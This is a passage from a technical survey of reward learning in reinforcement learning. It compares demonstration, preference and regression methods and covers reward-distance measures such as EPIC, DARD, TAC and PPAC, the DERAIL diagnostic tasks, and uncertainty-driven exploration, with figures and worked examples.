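Cao and colleagues tested PAIL on simulated robots with ten imperfect demonstrations and 60 synthetic comparisons. PAIL beat the best demonstration in 16 of 18 settings. In the 15 settings from one benchmark, its average normalised return was 0.86, compared with 0.68 for the best demonstration, 0.26 for PEBBLE and 0.36 for PEBBLE starting from a cloned policy. PAIL's lead over PEBBLE may be partly due to weak baselines. On the one-legged Hopper, PEBBLE's score fell from 0.78 to 0.29 with 1,400 comparisons instead of 60, which suggests unstable training.

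They also measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true reward. On a walking robot, the correlation was 0.91 within PAIL's demonstrations, including the added ones, but 0.65 on the rollouts that PEBBLE had collected. On a running robot, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.12. A reward learned from 60 comparisons can rank rollouts similar to those people have judged, but a policy learner that optimises it directly will soon produce rollouts unlike them.

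### Finding the steps that matter

PAIL weights whole rollouts, so it also copies the bad parts of good rollouts. Comparisons also don't show which steps made a segment better (section 3). *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to identify those steps.

For every step in a compared segment, their method searches the demonstrations for the most similar state and action and records the distance d to it. The step's weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), scaled so that the weights in a segment add up to 1. With τ = 0.7, the best value in their tests, three steps at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 get weights of 56%, 32% and 12%. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the weighted sum of the rewards instead of the plain sum, so training mostly changes the rewards of steps that resemble the expert's.

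Gao and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with fixed data, one demonstration and synthetic comparisons. They adapted earlier ways of combining the two kinds of data to the same setting. The success rates below are averages over the eight tasks:

| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Policy first cloned from the demonstration | 41.5% | 41.5% |
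| Extra comparisons in the style of D-REX | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| Steps weighted by similarity | 62.1% | 68.7% |

Cloning the policy first helped a lot in Atari but didn't help in these tests. The results are consistent, because a cloned policy helps by collecting better rollouts, and the data in these tests was fixed.

The weights also made the learned rewards rise and fall much as the true reward did. Without them, the model gave nearly the same reward to every step in a segment, since small differences that add up are enough to predict the winner. With 200 comparisons by real people, the method closed a box in 56.4% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70.0%, compared with 2.0% and 40.4% for the D-REX variant.

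The weights assume that the important steps are those that resemble the expert's. If a robot loses a comparison because it knocks over a glass, that step will probably be unlike anything in the demonstration, so it gets a low weight and the model learns little from the mistake.

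## Regression, preferences and demonstrations compared in one maze

The methods in earlier sections used different tasks, labels and policy learners, so their scores are hard to compare. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models by regression, from preferences and from demonstrations, all in PointMaze, the small maze from section 6 in which a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They generated all the data from one hidden reward. Their main purpose was to test EPIC, which measures how far a learned reward is from the true one without training a policy.

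### Three sets of data from one hidden reward

The regression model trained on 10 million steps, each labelled with its exact ground-truth reward. The preference model trained on 5 million steps cut into five-step segments, enough for 500,000 comparisons if each segment appears in one pair. The ground-truth reward decided every comparison. AIRL, the adversarial method from section 6, received 100,000 steps of expert behaviour and no reward labels. Gleave and colleagues trained one version of AIRL with a state-only reward and another whose reward could also depend on the action. AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, so they ran it five times and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return.

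Each update of the regression and preference models used a fresh batch of steps. Gleave and colleagues describe three sources of steps for this maze: rollouts from a random policy, from the expert, and from a mixture that has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. They do not specify which source supplied the training batches, although the choice affects what a reward model can learn (section 2).

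PPO trained the expert on the hidden reward in nine runs, and the best run supplied the demonstrations. PPO was also the policy learner inside AIRL, where it trained for a million steps on a changing reward. Finally, to test each finished reward, PPO trained nine new policies on it from scratch, for a million steps each. The reward's score was the average ground-truth return of these nine policies.

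### How a trained policy can mislead

A trained policy's score can make a good reward look bad or a bad reward look good (section 1). Gleave and colleagues illustrate the second case with two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy, which is to walk along the middle row, so a test without slipping would not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row and take a penalty of 1, because falling off the middle row brings a penalty of 4.

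Training policies is also slow. On a simpler task, 25 comparisons among five reward functions took over four hours with PPO but 17 seconds with a quick version of EPIC.

### EPIC, step by step

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping from both rewards, then measures how well the results correlate.

To remove the shaping, it replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

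R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E means an average, S and S′ are states drawn independently of each other, and A is a randomly drawn action. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, then subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term is the same for every step. Raising the potential of the old state by 1 lowers the reward by 1, but it also lowers the average that the formula subtracts by 1, so the two changes cancel. The potential of the new state cancels in the same way.

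We can try this on the corridor from section 1. The table uses the ground truth, the version shaped with potentials of 10, 20 and 0, and the faulty version that adds 3 to every step to the right. We assume that the agent stays in cell 3 with no further reward after reaching the goal, and that all cells are equally likely in the averages.

| Step | Ground truth | Shaped | Either one, after removing shaping | With the bonus of 3 | With the bonus, after removing shaping |
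|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | −1 | −2.33 | 0 | −3.43 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 8 | −2.33 | 3 | −1.33 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −11 | −2.33 | 0 | −2.43 |
| 2 → 3 | 10 | −10 | 4.67 | 13 | 5.77 |
| 3 → 3 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | −2.90 |

For example, the shaped reward for the step from cell 1 to cell 2 is 8. The average shaped reward is −7.67 for leaving cell 2, 2.33 for leaving cell 1 and 1.22 over all pairs of cells. The formula gives 8 + 0.9 × (−7.67) − 2.33 − 0.9 × 1.22 = −2.33, the same value as for the ground-truth reward.

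EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, known as the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores differences in scale. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. If the five steps in the table are equally common, the distance from the ground truth is 0 for the shaped reward and 0.11 for the reward with the bonus.

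When a task has too many states for a table, Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from samples. Their full version compares each of 32,768 steps with 32,768 random state-action pairs, which takes about a billion evaluations of each reward.

### When a small distance guarantees a small regret

A distance of 0.11 looks small, yet the bonus in the corridor makes the agent shuttle between cells 1 and 2 and lose its entire return. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on this kind of loss:

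regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the ground-truth reward. K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the behaviour of the best policies for the two rewards. If one of these policies is certain to take a particular step at some point, and that step makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 100. If the step is missing from the distribution altogether, no value of K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

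In the corridor, each of the five steps makes up 20% of the coverage distribution, so K is 5. The formula multiplies the distance by 16 × 5 / 0.1 = 800, before accounting for the size of the reward. The limit is therefore far above 9, the largest possible loss in the corridor. The formula guarantees that the regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it does not show that a distance of 0.11 is safe.

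The limit holds for any rules of movement, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps that the best policies take under those rules. Regret has no corresponding lower limit, because if every action led to a random state, all policies would do equally well and even a badly wrong reward would cause no regret.

### Results in the original and the changed maze

Gleave and colleagues measured EPIC distances with rollouts from the random policy, the expert and the mixture. They then tested each reward in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved, without retraining the reward models. Policies trained in the original maze run into the moved wall. The table shows distances multiplied by 1,000, so the largest possible value is 1,000.

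| Reward | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, expert rollouts | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

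The rewards learned by regression and from preferences both produced policies about as good as those trained on the ground truth. The preference reward was two to three times as far from the ground truth in EPIC distance as the regression reward, but the difference between the policies' returns in the original maze was well within the margin of error. The gap between good and bad rewards was larger, and EPIC clearly separated them.

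In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward got higher ground-truth returns than policies trained on the ground-truth reward, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. An optimal policy for the ground-truth reward would have scored at least as high, so PPO must have failed to find one when it trained on that reward. The preference reward may have been easier to learn from.

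The policies trained inside AIRL did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the state-action version. New policies trained on the same rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps AIRL's own policy took, but not for the different steps a new policy takes while learning.

This contradicts the result of Fu and colleagues, whose policies trained with AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal of the changed maze. The two experiments used different implementations and policy learners, and AIRL can be unstable, so its failure here may not be typical.

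Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler distances as baselines. One correlates the returns of whole rollouts under the two rewards, as the scatter plots in section 7 do informally. It is easy to compute, but shaping can distort it when rollouts start from different states. In a task where a point moves along a line, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

The other baseline searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other. The search is slow and often ends far from the best match. It gave a distance of 0.58 for the same pair, and in the maze some of its estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for the exact distance. Both baselines also depended heavily on which rollouts the steps came from. With random rollouts, the search-based distance was 96 times as large for AIRL's state-only reward as for the preference reward, but with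 expert rollouts it was only twice as large. EPIC ranked the learned rewards in the same order whichever rollouts were used, and its distances for them changed by less than a factor of two.

### Why the maze does not rank the methods

Regression had 100 times as many steps as AIRL had from the expert, and each of its steps came with the exact reward. A person working without a break would need 116 days to label that many steps at one per second, and 23 days to make 500,000 preference comparisons at four seconds each.

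The labels were also perfect, which especially helps regression and preferences because their models learn directly from the labels. Gleave and colleagues tested several settings for these two methods but kept AIRL's defaults except for the number of training steps. Choosing the best of five runs gave AIRL an advantage, but not enough to change the result. The task was a single small maze, and Gleave and colleagues note that they aimed to evaluate distance measures rather than reward learning algorithms.

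The result shows that regression and preferences can recover a reward that works for new policies when they have plenty of accurate labels. It also shows that a good policy from AIRL is weak evidence of a good reward. We cannot tell from this experiment which method would do best with the same amount of human effort.

### One set of chip layouts, used in two ways

In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) made a comparison with more equal data. They learned rewards for placing large components, such as memory blocks, on a chip. Earlier reinforcement learning methods mostly rewarded short wiring, but experts also consider qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how regular the layout is.

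They collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of one chip from each of two benchmarks. A finished layout does not show the order of the expert's decisions, so they assumed the expert had placed the blocks one at a time in a given order. This turned each layout into a demonstration with one step per block.

The demonstration method uses IQ-Learn, a form of IRL that trains a single Q network instead of alternating between training a reward model and a policy. It then calculates the reward from the Q values. The preference method pairs each of the expert's positions with a random legal one, labels the expert's as better and trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both methods then use PPO to train their policies, with the same type of network.

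To check the rewards, Chen and colleagues measured how often the expert's position got a higher reward than every one of a set of random alternatives:

| Chip | Untrained model | Demonstrations | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (used in training) | 2% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1 (used in training) | 4% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 (new but similar) | 7% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 (new and quite different) | 9% | 38% | 9% |

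The preference model was almost perfect on familiar chips but no better than an untrained model on superblue18. Chen and colleagues conclude that it generalises poorly to chips that differ a lot from the one it trained on. The comparisons may have been too easy. A random position is usually much worse than the expert's, so a model can rank the two correctly without learning to distinguish a good position from a nearly good one.

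The demonstration method also generally produced better layouts than the preference method. On seven new chips from the superblue benchmark, it had a better average rank on five of six measures of wiring, congestion and timing. On five new chips from the other benchmark, it was better on all five measures.

However, the accuracy test did not reliably predict layout quality. On superblue18, where the preference model scored only 9%, its policy beat the demonstration policy on four of the six measures (wire length and all three timing measures).

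Demonstrations therefore did better than preferences in the chip experiment, the reverse of the maze result. But the chip preferences came from the same layouts as the demonstrations, so they contained no extra human judgement. The experiment compares two ways of learning from an expert's finished work, so it doesn't show how demonstrations compare with people's opinions of an agent's attempts.

### A mirage behind the wall

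Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward for the maze, called Mirage, to score well on EPIC but produce bad policies. Mirage is identical to the ground truth except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on AIRL's state-action reward.

With random rollouts, the distance between Mirage and the ground truth was 17 on the scale of the earlier table, half that of the regression reward. With expert rollouts, it was 0.05, the same as the estimate for the ground truth itself. Both distances were low because random rollouts rarely reached the spot and the expert had no reason to go there. With the mixture, the distance rose to 397, because the expert's actions often took the agent round the wall and the random ones then took it off course.

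Testing with a trained policy has the same weakness, because a policy that never finds the spot would get a good score. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a coverage distribution that includes a wide range of plausible steps.

An overly narrow distribution can also reverse the ranking of ordinary learned rewards. When Gleave and colleagues confined random rollouts to a small square that excluded the goal, the distance was 705 for the regression reward and 558 for AIRL's state-action reward, even though the regression reward produced far better policies.

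### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC draws the states in its averages independently, so it needs rewards for impossible steps. In the corridor example, the average for leaving cell 1 included a jump straight to cell 3. We could assign that jump a reward, but a learned reward model was never trained on anything like it, so its output for that jump may be meaningless.

There is a sign of this problem in the maze data. Gleave and colleagues also tested an unrealistic coverage distribution, sampling each part of a step independently. The regression reward's distance rose from 36 to 398, the preference reward's rose to 433, and that of AIRL's state-only reward fell slightly to 541, so most of the gap between good and bad rewards disappeared.

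Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid such steps. It uses the same two stages as EPIC, but takes the next states in the averages from a model of the environment, which can be a simulator or a neural network trained on data. For cell 1 of the corridor, the average would include bumping into the wall and stepping to cell 2, but not jumping to cell 3.

They tested both distances on the robot arm and bouncing-ball tasks from section 2. The table gives distances from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000 and measured with random rollouts.

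| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm, regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm, preferences | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

On the robot arm, EPIC placed the preference reward slightly closer to the ground truth, although policies trained on that reward did much worse. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly on both tasks, but its values do not indicate how much return a policy will lose. The gap between the two rewards' DARD values was smaller on the robot arm than in the bouncing-ball task, while the gap in returns was much larger.

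Wulfe and colleagues also trained a regression model on steps that paired states with unrelated next states, the kind of impossible step that EPIC uses. In the bouncing-ball task, this model's EPIC distance was 14.4, compared with 690 for the ordinary regression model, although policies trained on the two models did about equally well. This is strong evidence that impossible steps caused EPIC's errors there.

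One disadvantage of DARD is that it assumes the environment will stay much the same, whereas EPIC also accounts for steps that might become possible after a change such as a moved wall. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly in PointMaze, because every step available from a given position has nearly the same reward. Subtracting the average reward of nearby steps therefore leaves mostly the reward model's noise.

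### Scoring a reward without the ground truth

EPIC and DARD need a reference reward, which is usually unavailable outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But someone still has to establish that the substitute is accurate.

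The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares a reward directly with people's preferences between rollouts. For each pair, it checks whether the preferred rollout has the higher return under the reward. The score is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P counts agreements, Q counts disagreements, X counts ties only in the reward's returns and Y counts ties only in the person's judgements. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. If a reward agrees with a person on eight of ten pairs and disagrees on two, with no ties, the score is 0.6.

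In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw the returns of 15 pairs of rollouts under their chosen weights, and six also saw the TAC score. Policies trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

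The difference was barely statistically significant. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, so roughly one of its rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One or two more successes would have changed the result considerably.

Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into Soft-TAC, a loss for training reward models. For each pair, the loss is 1 − tanh(αΔ), where Δ is the return of the preferred rollout minus that of the other, and α controls how sensitive the loss is to Δ. When the model ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin, the loss is close to 2 and barely changes if the model's predictions change slightly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, by contrast, a mistaken label on such a pair can distort the model (section 3).

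This made a clear difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Training on 1,429 comparisons based on lap times gave the reward for progress along the track a weight of 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy. The Soft-TAC policy averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, and the cross-entropy policy averaged 277.7 seconds.

With human labels on simpler tasks, the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy were not statistically significant. On Reacher, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy, compared with −3.5 for policies trained on the true reward. Both sets of policies stayed far from that return even with about 9,900 pairs per annotator. This is another reason not to expect the near-perfect preference result from PointMaze when people supply the labels.

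TAC can also miss errors when the pairs are easy to rank. Wang, Ou and colleagues tested it in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* on pairs of one rollout from a good policy and one from a mediocre policy. They added a bonus for an unrelated goal to the true reward, and the altered reward got a perfect TAC score of 1 even when the bonus was large.

Their own measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), uses the same pairs to create a longer ranking of policies:

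1. Estimate the expert's Q function from the preferred rollouts, which PPAC assumes came from an optimal policy.
2. Clone the policy that produced the rejected rollouts.
3. Improve the clone in small steps by making actions with a high estimated Q more likely, and save several policies along the way.
4. Run each saved policy and calculate its average return under the reward being tested.
5. Compare the order of these returns with the order in which the policies were saved, using Spearman's rank correlation.

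If a reward ranks five policies correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9. PPAC averages the correlations over the starting states in the data. No policy has to train on the reward being tested, so the same saved policies can test many rewards.

Wang and colleagues compared the measures on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent needs a key to open a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In both, the good policy had been trained on the true reward with PPO or SAC.

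| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped ground truth | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguished the faulty rewards from the correct ones, and shaping did not change its scores. But Wang and colleagues wrote all these rewards by hand, and a learned reward may have less regular errors than a bonus for another goal. The ranking also depends on an accurate estimate of the expert's Q function, which is hard to get from few rollouts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score applies only to behaviour within the range of the supplied rollouts, so PPAC could miss a mirage that none of its policies reach.

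## Small diagnostic tasks that separate the methods

The PointMaze results in section 8 do not show why one learned reward worked and another failed. The cause could have been the data, the learning method, PPO or a detail of the code. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small tasks that each test one ability, much as programmers test single functions before a whole program. When a method fails one, there are few possible causes.

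Freire and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL, behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, with PPO on the true reward as a baseline. Each method had 15 runs of 500,000 steps per task, each with a different random seed. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy, and the preference labels came from the true reward. They did not tune the methods, so the scores reflect the code as people would usually run it, not the best each method can do.

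### Gambles and causal entropy

In RiskyPath, the agent can walk to a goal through a middle state or take a shortcut. The shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a trap the other half. Each step at the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in the trap gives −100. Over an episode of five states, including the start, the safe path gives a total reward of 3, a successful shortcut gives 4, and a failed one gives −400. The shortcut averages −198, so the expert always takes the safe path.

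Maximum entropy IRL makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward (section 5). In a random environment, it also multiplies this exponential by the probability of the outcomes along the route. A successful shortcut therefore has a weight of 0.5 × e⁴ ≈ 27.3, the safe path e³ ≈ 20.1, and a failed shortcut practically 0. If we ignore routes that linger in the middle state, the formula predicts successful shortcuts 58% of the time and failed ones almost never. No agent could behave like this, because the shortcut leads to the trap half the time. A learner that uses the formula may therefore conclude that the shortcut is a good choice.

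Brian Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL. "Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what has already happened, and not on how chance will turn out later. The method gives each action a value

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [r(s, a, s′) + γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

where the sum covers the actions a′ available in s′, and makes the action's probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The agent controls its next action, so good options there raise the value more than bad ones lower it. It does not control which s′ it reaches, so the formula takes a plain average over those states. Ignoring discounting and the small entropy terms, the shortcut is now worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−400) = −198 and the safe path 3. The predicted probability of gambling is practically zero.

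Maximum entropy IRL did poorly on RiskyPath, while maximum causal entropy IRL did well. The other methods avoided the problem because they evaluate single steps instead of whole trajectories. When each action has only one possible outcome, the two IRL methods make the same predictions.

### Longer or shorter episodes, whatever the data

In EarlyTerm, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. Every step gives a reward of 1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to stay as long as possible in the first version and leave at once in the second.

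Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on the same demonstrations. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than a random policy when leaving was right. The third had the opposite results, so the difference must come from the code.

A likely cause is the sign of the reward. The form in section 6, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while the other common choice, log D, is always negative. When D reaches 0.5 late in training, these rewards are 0.69 and −0.69. Staying for ten steps then returns 6.9 with the first reward and −6.9 with the second, while leaving after two steps returns 1.4 or −1.4. Many implementations also assign a value of 0 to the end of an episode, which makes ending seem worse than continuing when rewards are positive and better when they are negative.

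The preference method's performance on EarlyTerm ranged from expert to random. It compared segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The reward model therefore kept its random starting values, and a run succeeded if these happened to have the right sign.

This bias can distort ordinary benchmarks in which an episode ends when the robot falls (section 3). In *IMITATION*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) therefore advise users of their software library to avoid tasks whose episodes vary in length. They switched off early endings in their own tests on five simulated robots. GAIL still closed at least 88% of the gap between a random policy and the expert on every robot, so it can do well without the bias. AIRL roughly matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper but closed only 9% of the gap on Ant and 28% on the two-legged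 Walker.

### When copying is enough

Behavioural cloning did either very well or very badly in *DERAIL*:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Behavioural cloning | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | Walk to the centre of a grid, given its position mixed with 20 random numbers | Near expert | Less robust to the noise |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a list of 50 numbers that has the larger sum | Matched the expert | Most fell short |
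| Parabola | Follow a curve by moving up or down | Close to random | Most did well |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping pairs | Close to random | Most did fairly well |

Freire and colleagues suggest that cloning has more trouble with unfamiliar states, whereas reward learners tend to pursue a goal. The task lengths fit this explanation, since LargestSum lasts a single step, while Parabola and Sort are long enough for a cloned policy's small mistakes to build up (section 6).

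Results on these tasks also depended on the implementation. One implementation of AIRL came close to the expert on Parabola, while another did worse than a random policy. A gap that large makes it risky to rank methods by one implementation of each.

### The half of the tree that the expert never visits

InitShift is a tree in which two choices between left and right lead to one of four end points, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert starts at the top and always goes right twice to collect the 2. The learner starts after a first step to the left, so it can reach only the first two end points. Its best choice is left, but the demonstrations don't cover that half of the tree.

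All the methods that learn from demonstrations failed. Those whose reward could depend on the action did worse than random, because the expert had only gone right and the learned reward was higher for going right. Methods with a state-only reward scored close to random. The preference method succeeded easily, since its comparisons came from the learner's own rollouts.

Its advantage came from where the data were collected. One demonstration from the learner's starting point would also have shown the answer, but more demonstrations from the top would not have helped. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. The paper calls a reward "partially identifiable" if several reward functions fit such data equally well.

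| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Rollouts of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits, which leaves rewards elsewhere almost free |
| Rollouts of an expert who makes random errors | Potential shaping, the split of an action's average reward among its possible outcomes, and steps that no rollout can reach |
| Exact returns of whole rollouts | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state, and steps that no rollout can reach |
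| Noisy comparisons of whole rollouts | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and steps that no rollout can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

The rows on noisy data assume that errors follow the learner's formula and that the learner knows how common they are. The last row also assumes comparisons that nobody would normally ask for, such as one between a single step and an empty clip. These determine the overall level of the reward, which comparing clips of equal length cannot do (section 3).

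We can check the first row on InitShift, ignoring discounting. If only the end points have rewards, the expert's choice to go right implies that both end points on the left are worth less than 2. Their values could be 1 and −1, but they could also be −1 and 1, which would send the learner the wrong way. If other states can have rewards too, the limit of 2 no longer holds. An end point on the left could be worth 50 if the first step to the left had a reward of −60, because the expert would still do better by going right.

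An imperfect expert would reveal more. Suppose the expert follows the causal entropy formula with the true rewards. It goes left at the top in about 28% of rollouts, and in 88% of those it chooses the end point worth 1 over the one worth −1. The log-odds of that second choice, log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2, equal the difference between the two rewards. If the formula multiplies every reward by ten, the expert makes fewer mistakes and goes left only about once in 22,000 rollouts. Unlimited data would still determine the difference, but a realistic dataset would probably contain no rollouts that go left.

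Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy if the environment stays the same. The exception is comparisons without errors, which may not show whether a gamble is worth taking (section 3). This result does not cover InitShift, because the learner starts in a different place from the expert.

### Avoiding states that nobody has judged

The preference method did worse than the methods that learn from demonstrations in Branching, the task from section 2 with ten choices in a row and a reward only at the end. Methods that learn from demonstrations can copy the path, while the preference method has to find it first.

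A random policy would reach the goal about 49 times in the 50,000 rollouts of a full run. But Freire and colleagues note that the preference method has to find the goal several times before its reward model changes much, and its policy does not stay random for long. As in the corridor example in section 4, an early error in the reward model can keep the policy away from the behaviour that would correct the error.

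Suppose the reward model has correctly learned that one room is worth 5. A second room is worth 10, but no comparison has included it, so the model's output there is arbitrary, say 1. When the policy enters the second room, it gets a reward of 1 and learns to avoid the room. The person making the comparisons then sees few or no clips of that room, so the model's output there stays at 1.

Freire and colleagues tried three changes to the preference method:

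- They slowed down policy learning, so that the policy would keep trying different actions for longer.
- They replaced 10% of the policy's actions with random ones when collecting rollouts for comparison.
- They added a bonus for steps that had rarely appeared in comparisons, even if the policy took them often during training.

The bonus grows with the error of a network trained to predict the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The first network trains only on rollouts that have been used in comparisons, so its error and the bonus are larger on other behaviour.

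All three changes raised the scores on Branching, though slower learning helped only modestly. Random actions were the safest choice, doing about as well as the original method or better on every task. The bonus also helped a lot on LargestSum, but it did badly on Parabola and on ProcGoal, where the agent must walk to a goal on a large grid. Freire and colleagues suspect that the bonus made the agent explore too much in tasks with so many states.

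Occasional random actions also have limits. If a policy in Branching has settled on nine correct choices and one wrong one, replacing 10% of its actions with random ones takes it to the goal in about 3% of rollouts. If it has settled on five wrong choices, it reaches the goal in about one in four million rollouts, compared with one in 1,024 for a fully random policy.

### Planning for uncertainty

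Later methods choose more carefully where to explore. *SENIOR* (2025) rewards the agent for visiting states that are unfamiliar but also resemble what people have preferred, which should reduce the time it spends on states that are merely new. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent plan its exploration. Their method learns a model of the environment and uses it to imagine the results of many action sequences. It scores each sequence of H steps by

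Σₜ γᵗ(r̂ + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d) + γᴴ(Q̂ + λ_qσ_q)

where r̂ is the predicted reward and Q̂ the predicted return after the last step. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the later return, which the method estimates from the disagreement within groups of networks. The weights λ adjust automatically during training. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

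In the example with two rooms, suppose the predicted reward is 5 for the familiar room, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 1 for the unjudged room, with an uncertainty of 5. If the score is the predicted reward plus the reward uncertainty with a weight of 1, and no other terms, the familiar room scores 5.5 and the unjudged room scores 6, so the agent goes to the unjudged room. Comparisons can then correct the prediction. The method also chooses segments to compare that have both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Once it has used its budget of comparisons, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

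Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic comparisons. They averaged success over all of training, so methods that learned sooner scored higher. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version that planned without the uncertainty terms and chose comparisons in the ordinary way. RUNE, which has no model of the environment and gives a bonus where reward models disagree, averaged 60.8%. The gains were largest on some of the harder tasks. On opening a drawer, for example, UBP2 scored 77.7%, the version without uncertainty terms scored 43.7%, and RUNE scored 35.9%.

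They then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without uncertainty about later return | 74.3% |
| Without uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| With ordinary choice of comparisons | 69.3% |

The term for reward uncertainty made almost no difference, although it most directly addresses the problem of unjudged states. The other terms may have much of the same effect, since a state the agent has rarely visited usually has both an uncertain reward and uncertain dynamics. The results are also too noisy to rank the parts firmly. Removing both the reward and environment terms gave 72.5%, which is better than removing the environment term alone.

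Nabail and colleagues proved that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided that the errors in the predicted returns also shrink. The proof requires accurate estimates of uncertainty, which they acknowledge groups of neural networks may not provide. If all the networks agree on a wrong reward for a state, its estimated uncertainty is low, so the planner does not prioritise visiting it.

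## Training a new policy on a learned reward: the HalfCheetah experiments

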